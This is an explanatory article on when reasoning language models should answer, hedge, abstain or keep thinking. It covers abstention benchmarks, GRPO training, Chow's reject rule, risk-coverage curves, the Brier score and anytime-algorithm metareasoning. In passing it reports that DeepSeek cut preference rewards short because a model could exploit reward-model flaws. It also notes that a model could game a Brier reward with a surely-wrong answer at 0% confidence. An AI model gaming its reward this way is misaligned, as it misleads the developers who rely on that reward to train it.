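# Training reasoning models to abstain rather than confabulate under limited compute

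## What can a reasoning model do when it may be wrong?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. Such models do well at competition mathematics, programming and science, but like all language models they can confabulate, or hallucinate, which means giving a fluent, definite answer without an adequate basis for it. A model can instead abstain by writing "I don't know" or by passing the question on to a person or a stronger model. The choice also depends on compute, because thinking uses tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes), and a model that can't answer a question after a thousand tokens may be able to after ten thousand.

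*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but didn't specify what the reasoning should contain. During training, the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

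The thinking budget is the number of tokens, or other compute, that a model may use on a question before it must finish. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) enforced a budget directly in *s1*. To cut thinking short, they inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, which made the model give its current best answer. To prolong it, they suppressed that marker and added the word "Wait". Commercial limits are looser. OpenAI tells developers that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, bills for them, and lets developers cap the total. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer can pay for the tokens and get no visible answer. Anthropic's recent Claude models no longer accept a fixed number of thinking tokens, according to *Adaptive thinking* in Amazon's AWS documentation. Developers instead choose an effort level, and the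 model determines how much to think, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. A current model may therefore face a hard limit, a soft instruction to be brief, or both.

### Four choices on one problem

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Game24 puzzles to test whether models can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. One such puzzle is whether the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, each used once, can make 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets.

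Suppose a model has spent 400 tokens trying to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. It has found that 3 × 8 is 24, but this leaves a 3 and an 8 unused, and about 25 attempts to include them have failed. The model could now answer that the puzzle can't be solved. It could hedge by giving an answer and the probability that it is right, such as "probably not, 70%". It could also decline to answer or keep reasoning.

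More thinking would help here, because 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is 8 ÷ ⅓, which is 24. At token 400, though, nothing available to the model shows that a solution exists. The numbers have six distinct orderings, and there are 64 ways to choose the three operations and five ways to place the brackets. That makes 1,920 expressions, many of them equivalent. At 15 tokens each, a full search would take about 29,000 tokens. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from further thinking minus the penalty for the compute used. If the model stops, whether it should answer or abstain depends on the answering threshold, which is the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining under a given scoring rule.

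The model can make these choices at any point while it is thinking. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts abstention methods by when the decision is made. A model that decides from the question alone wastes no compute but has little information, because the same model can reason well or badly on the same question. Deciding after the complete response gives it the most information but saves no compute. A model can also decide partway through, dropping a line of reasoning once it looks unlikely to succeed.

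A "no" at token 400 would be a confabulation, since twenty-five failures out of 1,920 possibilities don't rule out a solution. Suppose another run searches everything and reaches 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but miscalculates the bracket as ⅔, gets 12 and rejects the expression. Its final "no" is just as wrong, but it is an honest mistake, because a full search would justify that answer if every calculation were correct. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the mistake from the confabulation.

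Definitions of confabulation differ on this point. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, applies the word to erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, which would include the slip. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish this from learned misconceptions that a model repeats consistently and from systematic failures of reasoning. The decision to abstain should depend on whether the model has a basis for its answer, so here a definite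 answer without one counts as a confabulation even when it turns out to be right.

The boundary of abstention is also unclear. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that models should and should not answer, counts as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that communicates uncertainty or caveats. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "partial abstention" for a response in which the model says it cannot answer but then suggests an answer anyway. On the stricter usage, that response is a hedge, and counting hedges as abstentions raises the abstention rate a benchmark reports. Some experimenters avoid the problem by specifying the form an abstention must take. The prompt in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tells the model to write "I don't know."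 in the answer box for a mathematics problem and then give its reason.

In their survey, Wen and colleagues classify refusing harmful requests as a branch of abstention, under the heading of human values. These refusals differ from other abstention because a model that declines to write malware may be able to write it, and more thinking would not make the request acceptable. The rest of the subject concerns questions that a model would probably get wrong or that nobody could answer.

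### Three grounds for declining

Some questions are unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark also covers questions with no known answer, false premises, information that has become outdated since training, matters of opinion, and requests whose intent is unclear. A math problem may also have no solution, such as making 24 from four 1s, which can reach at most 4. Peng and colleagues built more elaborate cases by adding contradictions to competition problems and by blocking a junction that every path through a maze must cross.

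Other questions have an answer, but the model can't reach it. Peng and colleagues distinguish these from unanswerable questions and train models to use a separate label for each. Their results suggest the distinction is real. Google's Gemini 3 solved 95% of the AIME problems in their test but flagged only 21.2% of the contradictory versions, so a model can be very good at solving problems and still often miss that a problem has no solution. They judge whether a solvable problem is out of the model's reach by sampling several attempts and counting how many succeed.

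Some other questions are ones the model could solve, but not within this budget. With 2,000 tokens left, it may have no chance of finishing the search on 3, 3, 8 and 8, while with 30,000 it could finish. In an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model solved 15 of 30 AIME problems (50%) when it stopped thinking without intervention, and 17 (57%) when the researchers made the same model continue on the same problems. Two problems is a small difference, and accuracy flattened once they had overridden the model's attempt to stop six times. Overriding it too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

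The usual classifications give the budget little separate attention. Wen and colleagues consider the query, the model and human values, while Peng and colleagues consider solvability and capability. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with its "operational capability boundary", which separates the questions a model eventually solves from those it does not under a fixed evaluation setup. On questions past this boundary, models often loop or accumulate errors until they run out of tokens. Among the questions that models did solve, those nearest the boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as the rest, so models would presumably fail on those first if the budget were cut.

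Let *p*(*q*, *b*) be the probability that a given model answers question *q* correctly with budget *b*. For an unanswerable question, *p* is zero at every budget. For a question out of the model's reach, *p* stays low as *b* grows. When the model lacks only budget, *p* is low at the current *b* but high at some larger one. Whether the model should abstain therefore depends on the budget as well as the question and the model. A developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" to every question it fails at 4,000 tokens also trains it to decline some that it could solve at 30,000.

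The remedies also differ. The dog's owner should supply its weight, a question beyond the model's ability should go to a stronger model or an expert, and a question the model ran out of budget on may only need a larger budget. The user can't tell from a bare "I don't know" which remedy would help. It is also hard to distinguish questions beyond the model's ability from those that need more budget, because developers can test budgets only up to some limit, and below a million tokens, a problem the model would solve at that budget looks the same as one it would never solve.

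### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Once a model may decline, a single accuracy figure no longer describes it. The table below shows an invented model on ten questions.

| Question | Response | Stated confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered | 95% | Yes |
| 2 | Answered | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Answered | 95% | Yes |
| 4 | Answered | 95% | No |
| 5 | Answered | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | Answered | 50% | No |
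| 7 | Answered | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | Answered | 50% | No |
| 9 | Declined | – | – |
| 10 | Declined | – | – |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. If the model had also declined questions 5 to 8, its coverage would have dropped to 40% and its selective accuracy would have risen to 75%, but it would have given two fewer right answers.

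A model's selective accuracy and the share of problems it declines mean little without each other. Davidov and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on olympiad problems, and it normally solved 16% of them. With their early-stopping method, it reached a selective accuracy of 64% but declined 90% of the problems. Per thousand problems, that means 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, instead of 160 right and 840 wrong. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

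A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The invented model was calibrated at 50% confidence, where half its answers were right, but overconfident by 20 points at 95%, where three in four were right. A real test would need far more than four questions per level. Calibration does not guarantee useful abstention. A model that attached 62.5% confidence to all eight answers would be perfectly calibrated on this table, but its confidence scores would not help identify which answers to withhold.

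### How developers train reasoning models

Much of the training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and sets the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical formula, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

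Many developers update models from rewards using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the reward for each sampled answer with the rewards for the other answers sampled for the same prompt.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16.
2. The program scores each answer. Say 4 are right and 12 wrong, so that the average reward is 0.25.
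3. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (0.43 in this case). The right answers get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the text of answers with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of the others less so. It limits the size of each step and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

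PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the reward the model can expect. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. As a result, if all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so when an answer fails, training makes its sound steps less likely along with the error that caused the failure.

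In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, such as writing a tactful letter.

In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek combined rewards for checked answers with preference scores. A language model, rather than people, compared the responses for helpfulness. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

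## When is declining better than answering?

Whether early stopping improved Phi-3's results on olympiad problems depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. Per thousand problems, always answering (160 right, 840 wrong) scores 160 − 840*L*, and early stopping (64 right, 36 wrong) scores 64 − 36*L*. Early stopping scores higher when *L* exceeds about 0.12. Above *L* = 1.78, its score is negative, and the model would do better to decline every problem.

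### Chow's rule

The same prices settle what to do on a single question. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when (1 + *L*)*p* > *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than the answering threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | Answering threshold | Expected score of an answer at *p* = 70% | Expected score of an answer at *p* = 95% |
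|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | +0.5 |

If the model working on the Game24 puzzle really has a 70% chance of being right that 3, 3, 8 and 8 can't make 24, it should give that answer when *L* is 1 and decline when *L* is 3.

The penalty can also be calculated from the threshold. Solving *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for *L* gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), so an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence corresponds to a penalty of 3 points, and a 99% threshold corresponds to 99 points. Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed stating such thresholds in benchmark questions.

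C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, for machines that read printed characters on documents such as bank checks. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and a sequel from 1970. Poor printing could make a character ambiguous, and Chow wanted to know when the machine should reject it instead of guessing. With losses *w* for an error, a rejection and a correct reading, the machine should accept its best guess when the probability of that guess exceeds

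(*w*<sub>error</sub> − *w*<sub>reject</sub>) / (*w*<sub>error</sub> − *w*<sub>correct</sub>).

Losses of *L* for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a right answer again give a threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*). Because the formula is a ratio of differences, adding the same number to all three losses, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. A test that gives 0 for a right answer, −1 for an abstention and −10 for a wrong answer has the same 90% threshold as one that gives +1, 0 and −9, although it looks much harsher. Later work often assigns a loss of 1 to an error, *c* to a rejection and 0 to a right answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses these losses, which give a threshold of 1 − *c*.

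Chow's 1957 paper also allowed some errors to be worse than others. Misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. The machine computes the expected loss of every possible output, including rejection, and chooses the one with the smallest loss. The most probable answer therefore isn't always the best one. If a model assigns slightly more probability to a dose of 50 mg than to 5 mg, it might still do better to decline, because an overdose could be much worse than an underdose.

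In the 1970 paper, Chow worked out how many errors extra rejections prevent. At a threshold of 90%, the model would get borderline questions right nine times in ten, so declining ten more of them prevents one wrong answer and gives up nine right ones. At a threshold of 99%, preventing one more error means declining a hundred questions. Chow remarked that this matched practical experience, in which removing the last few errors generally took excessive rejection. Chow also proved that if the probabilities are correct, a machine with a 90% threshold gets at most 10% of its accepted characters wrong. The error rate will usually be lower, since most accepted characters lie well above the threshold.

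### Passing the question on

An abstention can be worth more or less than 0 when someone or something else then handles the question. Chow's rejected characters were rescanned or inspected by hand, and a language model's question may go to a human expert or a stronger model. Let *V* be the expected score from passing the question on. Answering is then better when (1 + *L*)*p* − *L* > *V*, so the threshold for *p* becomes (*L* + *V*)/(1 + *L*), which is higher than before if *V* is positive and lower if *V* is negative.

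If the expert is right with probability *q* and charges a fee worth *k* points, *V* is (1 + *L*)*q* − *L* − *k*. Substituting this into the threshold gives a simple condition:

*p* > *q* − *k*/(1 + *L*).

The model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the expert's, after an allowance for the fee. If *L* = 9, the expert is right 98% of the time and the fee is 0.3 points, passing the question on is worth 0.5 points and the threshold for answering is 95%. An answer with a 92% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points, which is better than abstaining but worse than passing the question on. With a fallback that is right only 80% of the time and a fee of 0.1 points, passing the question on is worth −1.1 points. The model should then ignore the fallback, and the threshold returns to 90% because the model can still say "I don't know".

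In these sums the expert is equally good at every question, which is unrealistic because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the expert too. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, state Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary by input, so it can account for this. If one of them has to answer an obscure question, and the model has a 60% chance of being right while the expert has 55%, sending it to the expert wastes the fee and lowers accuracy. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send it anyway.

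The general rule, which also covers answers that are not simply right or wrong, is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining (Soen, 2025, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*). For numerical predictions scored by squared error, Cheng and colleagues showed that the best policy is to predict the mean, but decline when the variance of the true value exceeds the penalty.

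### Risk and coverage

Often nobody can say what *L* should be. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, and ask what penalty to assign to a needless handover and to a mistake. It may be easier to set a tolerable error rate, or the share of questions that a limited staff of experts can handle.

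Selective classification, the theory of when to answer and when to decline, describes a system as two functions. One produces an answer, and the other decides whether to release it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure the pair by its coverage and its risk. When answers are simply right or wrong, risk is the share of released answers that are wrong, or one minus the selective accuracy. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. The table shows results for an invented model on 1,000 questions, sorted by the model's stated confidence, and its last two columns give the curve.

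| Questions | Stated confidence | Share right | Coverage if the model answers these and all above | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99% | 95% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | 70% | 11.4% |
| 200 | 80% | 50% | 90% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% | 100% | 26.0% |

At full coverage, where the model answers every input, the curve shows its ordinary error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the other end, asking how many inputs a classifier can accept if it must never be wrong. They assumed noise-free data and a perfect classifier among the candidates. The best policy is then to answer only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. With a finite number of candidates, the share of inputs this policy rejects shrinks as the training data grow. For linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary, they found data on which any system guaranteed never to be wrong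 must reject every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv built a practical version for a network that is already trained. Their algorithm sorts labeled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a cutoff. At each cutoff it tries, it counts the errors among the examples above the cutoff and computes an upper bound on the true error rate, because the sample may contain unusually few errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network was wrong 6.5% of the time when it classified everything. With a target of at most 1% error, it classified 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it classified 96%. The bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labeled examples.

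The quality of the curve depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. One was the network's highest output. The other measured how much the result varied when the network was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the highest output and more than 20% with the variation score.

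For a fixed coverage, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a model must answer 400 of 1,000 questions, and it answers one with a 60% chance of success while declining one with an 80% chance. Swapping the two adds 0.2 expected right answers without changing the coverage. Any such swap improves the selection, so the best selection is the 400 questions with the highest chances of success. Ranking by the invented model's stated confidences selects these questions even though the confidences are all too high, and it would still do so if 4, 3, 2 and 1 replaced 99%, 95%, 80% and 60%.

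### The right rule with the wrong probabilities

Suppose the same model faces a penalty of *L* = 9 and applies Chow's rule to its stated confidence. The threshold is 90%, so it answers the top 700 questions. The first 400 earn an average of 0.5 points each, or 200 in all. The next 300 have a true success rate of 80%, so they lose an average of 1 point each, or 300 in all. The total is −100, which is worse than if the model had declined every question, even though it followed the correct rule exactly. With accurate probabilities, it would have answered only the first 400 and scored +200.

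This failure can happen even when the model's confidence ranks its answers well, and someone with labeled questions could fix it by moving the cutoff to a stated confidence of, for example, 97%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that fixing the rejection cost, the risk or the coverage leads to the same kind of optimal strategy, and that a score with the correct ordering is enough to construct it. But the way to find the cutoff differs. For a fixed coverage, one goes down the ranked list until reaching that coverage. For a fixed penalty, the cutoff is a particular probability of being right, and finding it requires either labeled data or calibrated confidence scores. A model given a new penalty in its prompt has no labeled data for that penalty, so it has to rely on its calibration.

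Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if the threshold for answering is 80%, a model should answer whether its true probability of being correct is 88% or 96%. With a single known penalty for wrong answers, the model therefore only needs to know whether that probability is above the threshold, and their training method estimates this directly. If the penalty varies between users, so does the threshold, and calibration errors at any level of confidence can lead to a wrong decision.

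Moving a single confidence cutoff also won't help if the model is overconfident in law but well calibrated in arithmetic. A legal answer with a stated confidence of 95% may be less reliable than an arithmetic answer at 90%, but any cutoff that rejects the legal answer also rejects the arithmetic one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) addresses the same problem in pattern recognition. Its abstract reports that Chow's rule, which uses one threshold, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class. A language model could similarly use a separate threshold for each subject, provided that it can tell the subjects apart.

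### Hedging and honest probabilities

To choose between answering and declining, a model has to apply a confidence threshold. If it gives a hedged answer instead, each user can apply their own. Suppose the model says "probably not, 70%" about the Game24 puzzle. A user who loses 1 point for an error can act on that answer, while a user who loses 9 can ignore it. A bare "no" would mislead the second user, and "I don't know" would deprive the first of a useful answer. The hedged answer helps both users only if the model's evidence supports 70% confidence.

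A proper scoring rule gives a model a reason to report that figure. It assigns a score to each pair of stated probability and outcome, in such a way that no report has a better expected score than the true probability. If every other report has a strictly worse one, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the best-known example. Write *r* for the stated probability that the answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (*r* − *y*)², and lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

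*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *r* = *p*, so only reporting the true probability gives the lowest (best) expected score. When *p* = 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 95% gives 0.2725, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

Squaring is essential. If the score were just the distance between *r* and *y*, honestly reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 100% would give a better (lower) score of 0.30. That rule would reward a model for claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

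The proof also assumes that the answer is fixed. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is either 0 or 1, so a model that can choose its answer could get a perfect Brier score by giving one that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This matters when developers use the score as a training reward.

### From many thresholds to one score

The Brier score and Chow's rule are closely connected. Imagine that a model states *r* before anyone knows the user's threshold *t*, and that the user then accepts the answer if *r* exceeds *t*. To put all users on one scale, let an accepted answer earn 1 − *t* if it is right and lose *t* if it is wrong. The ratio of loss to gain is *t*/(1 − *t*), as Chow's rule requires. Now average over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only users with *t* below *r* accept the answer, so the average is

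- if the answer is right, ∫₀<sup>*r*</sup> (1 − *t*) d*t* = *r* − *r*²/2 = ½ − ½(1 − *r*)²;
- if the answer is wrong, −∫₀<sup>*r*</sup> *t* d*t* = −½*r*².

Both equal minus half the Brier score, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the report. Minimizing the Brier score is therefore the same as getting the best average result for users whose thresholds are evenly spread.

This also explains why an honest report, *r* = *p*, is optimal. Each user does best to accept exactly when *p* exceeds *t*, and an honest report leads every user to do so. The argument works for any distribution of thresholds, and each distribution yields its own proper score. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), the average score over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then scores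 about −3.6, and one at 100% scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Because the Brier score averages over thresholds, a model with a good score may still abstain badly at the one threshold that matters to a particular user. The invented model overstates an 80% chance as 95%, which adds only 0.0225 to its expected Brier score because the error affects only users with thresholds between 80% and 95%. At *L* = 9, the threshold falls in that range, and answering such a question scores a full point less than abstaining, on average.

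### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule assumes that someone has specified how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining. A chatbot usually doesn't know this, because a question about a drug could come from a student or from a nurse about to give an injection. Hedging leaves the user, who may know the stakes, to decide whether to rely on the answer.

The rule also assumes the probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow's papers covered the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice". A reasoning model has to estimate its own chance of being right.

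Each question is a separate decision unless expert capacity is limited. If experts can take only 20 questions a day, sending them one leaves less room for the next, so the fee *k* should rise until the model sends about 20. Coverage is then fixed, and how the model ranks the questions matters more than the exact probabilities it assigns.

Finally, the model must choose now, based on its current probability of being right. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the model should decline and score 0 if it is 70% likely to be right at token 400 of its Game24 search. The full search of about 29,000 tokens would probably find the solution and earn a point. One could treat further thinking as another fallback with its own value *V*, but that value depends on what the model will find and when it will stop, and Chow's rule doesn't provide either.

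## When is more thinking worth its cost?

Further thinking is valuable when it can change what the model does next. Computer scientists worked out how to measure this value in the 1980s, for robots and medical programs that had to act before they could finish calculating. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the objects arrive irregularly and the belt may speed up. If its procedure gave no answer until it had finished, the robot would often have no classification in time.

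Dean and Boddy proposed using what they named anytime algorithms, which return an answer whenever someone interrupts them and give better answers the longer they run. A reasoning model is close to an anytime algorithm when developers can cut its thinking short and still get an answer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.

### How long to run

A performance profile shows how the value of an algorithm's answer grows with computing time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes. With diminishing returns, each extra second adds less than the one before. With a one-shot profile, the answer is worth nothing until the algorithm finishes, and more time adds nothing after that.

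The best time to stop also depends on how much delay reduces the value of an answer. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; originally from 1987) considers a patient in intensive care whose breathing problems are changing quickly. A program estimates the probability of a certain condition to decide whether to start a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but any estimate is worth less the longer the patient waits. The estimate's net value rises and then falls, so the program should stop at the peak, even though more time would still make it more precise. If the patient suddenly gets worse, a cruder method that improves quickly at first may become more useful than a slower, more precise one. Under severe time pressure, a stored default policy may be worth more than anything the program could compute. Abstention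 is this kind of default for a reasoning model, since it is available immediately and thinking doesn't improve it.

The simplest way to use a profile is to choose the running time in advance. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) calls this fixed allocation and notes that it works well when there is little uncertainty about how fast the answer will improve or how urgent it will become. Otherwise it can be better to monitor the run and decide along the way when to stop. Suppose a model solves half its problems after 2,000 tokens and the other half after 10,000, a right answer scores 1 point, and every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.05 points. If every run stops at 2,000 tokens and the model abstains on the unsolved half, it scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points per problem. If every run continues to 10,000, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model instead stops as soon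 as it recognizes that it has solved a problem, it uses 6,000 tokens on average and scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

For monitoring, Hansen and Zilberstein use a dynamic performance profile, which gives the probability of reaching each level of quality after some more computation, given the current level. For a reasoning model deciding whether to answer, quality is *p*, its probability of being right, so the model needs a profile that gives the probability of each value of *p* after another block of thinking, given the current value.

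### Answer, abstain or think

At each step, the model can compare three expected scores. Answering now earns (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Abstaining earns 0. Thinking earns the average score of the best choice after the next block of reasoning, minus the deduction for using that block.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering is worth 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6 points on average, so if the model had to stop now, it should abstain. Suppose also that another block of thinking would move *p* to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. At 90%, the model would answer and earn 0.6 points on average. At 30%, it would abstain and earn 0. The block therefore adds 0.3 points on average before its cost, so the model should think if the cost is lower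 than that and abstain otherwise.

If the block could only move *p* to 70% or 50%, it would be worthless, because both are below the 75% answering threshold and the model would abstain either way. The table adds two cases in which the model would already answer.

| *p* now | *p* after one block (equal chances) | Best score without thinking | Average best score after thinking | Value of the block before its cost |
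|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% or 30% | 0 (abstain) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 70% or 50% | 0 (abstain) | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% or 60% | 0.2 (answer) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 100% or 80% | 0.6 (answer) | 0.6 | 0 |

In the third row, thinking is useful because it may lead the model to withhold an answer it would otherwise have given. In the last row, the model becomes more or less confident but answers either way.

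These checks are worthwhile because the model can abstain. If the model in the first row had to give the same answer regardless of the check's result, it would earn 0.6 points half the time and lose 1.8 the other half. Its average would be −0.6, the same as without thinking.

A higher penalty doesn't always justify more thinking. For the block that leads to a 90% or 30% chance of being right, the value before costs is 0.2 points at *L* = 1 and 0.3 at *L* = 3, but zero at *L* = 9, where answering with a 90% chance of being right only breaks even. The value is highest, at 0.375 points, when *L* = 1.5, because the answering threshold is then 60% and answering and abstaining have the same expected score before the block.

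In every row of the table, the two later probabilities average out to the current one. They must when the model's probabilities are consistent and it is only checking a fixed answer, because the current probability should already include any expected increase. But thinking can also produce a different answer, and then the probability of the best available answer can rise on average. In the Game24 puzzle, the model puts the probability that 3, 3, 8 and 8 can't make 24 at 70%. A full, error-free search would make the answer certain, whether it found a solution or ruled one out. With *L* = 3, this raises the expected score from 0 to 1, so the search is worth up to 1 point. With *L* = 1, answering "no" without searching already has an expected score of 0.4, so the search is worth only 0.6.

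### Looking more than one step ahead

The worked example assumes that the next block of thinking is the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this single-step assumption to choose which moves a game-playing program should examine. They showed that the assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search method with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

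The assumption can make a model stop too early. Suppose the first block can move *p* only from 60% to 70% or 50%, but a second block would move it from 70% to 100% or 40%. Each block deducts 0.1 points, and *L* is still 3. A model that looks only one block ahead abstains, because the first block has no benefit on its own. A better plan is to think for one block, continue only if *p* reaches 70%, and answer only if it then reaches 100%. This plan earns 1 point a quarter of the time and uses 1.5 blocks on average, so its expected score is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 points.

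The Game24 search is similar. Suppose the model loses 0.02 points per thousand tokens and at most one of the 1,920 expressions works. Another 1,000 tokens would cover about 3.5% of the expressions. Since there is a 30% chance that a solution exists, the model has about a 1% chance of finding it in that block. If it doesn't, its confidence in "no" rises from 70% to about 71%, still too low to answer. The block's expected gain is therefore 0.01 points, less than the 0.02-point penalty, so under a one-step rule the model abstains, even though the full search would earn 1 point and lose at most 0.58 to the token penalty.

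*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. The rule tends to err by stopping too soon, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Hansen and Zilberstein show that the rule makes no error if evaluating it takes negligible time, the expected gain from each further step never grows as the answer improves, and the cost of a step never falls. The Game24 search doesn't meet the condition on gains, because most of the benefit of ruling out a solution comes late.

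To look further ahead, one can work backward from the end of the budget. With no blocks left, the model can only answer or abstain, so the value of its position is whichever scores higher. With *n* blocks left, each costing *c*, the value is

*V*(*p*, *n*) = max{ (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*, 0, E[*V*(*p*′, *n* − 1)] − *c* },

where *p*′ is the probability after the next block and E denotes the average over its possible values. Hansen and Zilberstein solve an equation of this form with two choices, stopping and continuing, and abstention adds the zero. Their program calculates the best choice for every combination of quality and time before the run starts. During the run, it only has to look up the answer.

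The amount of worthwhile thinking is also limited. *Selecting Computations* proves that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and *L* is 3, learning for certain whether its answer is right would be worth 0.6 points, since it would then answer only when it was right and abstain otherwise. If the cost of a block is 0.05 points, the model should use at most 12 blocks on average to check that answer.

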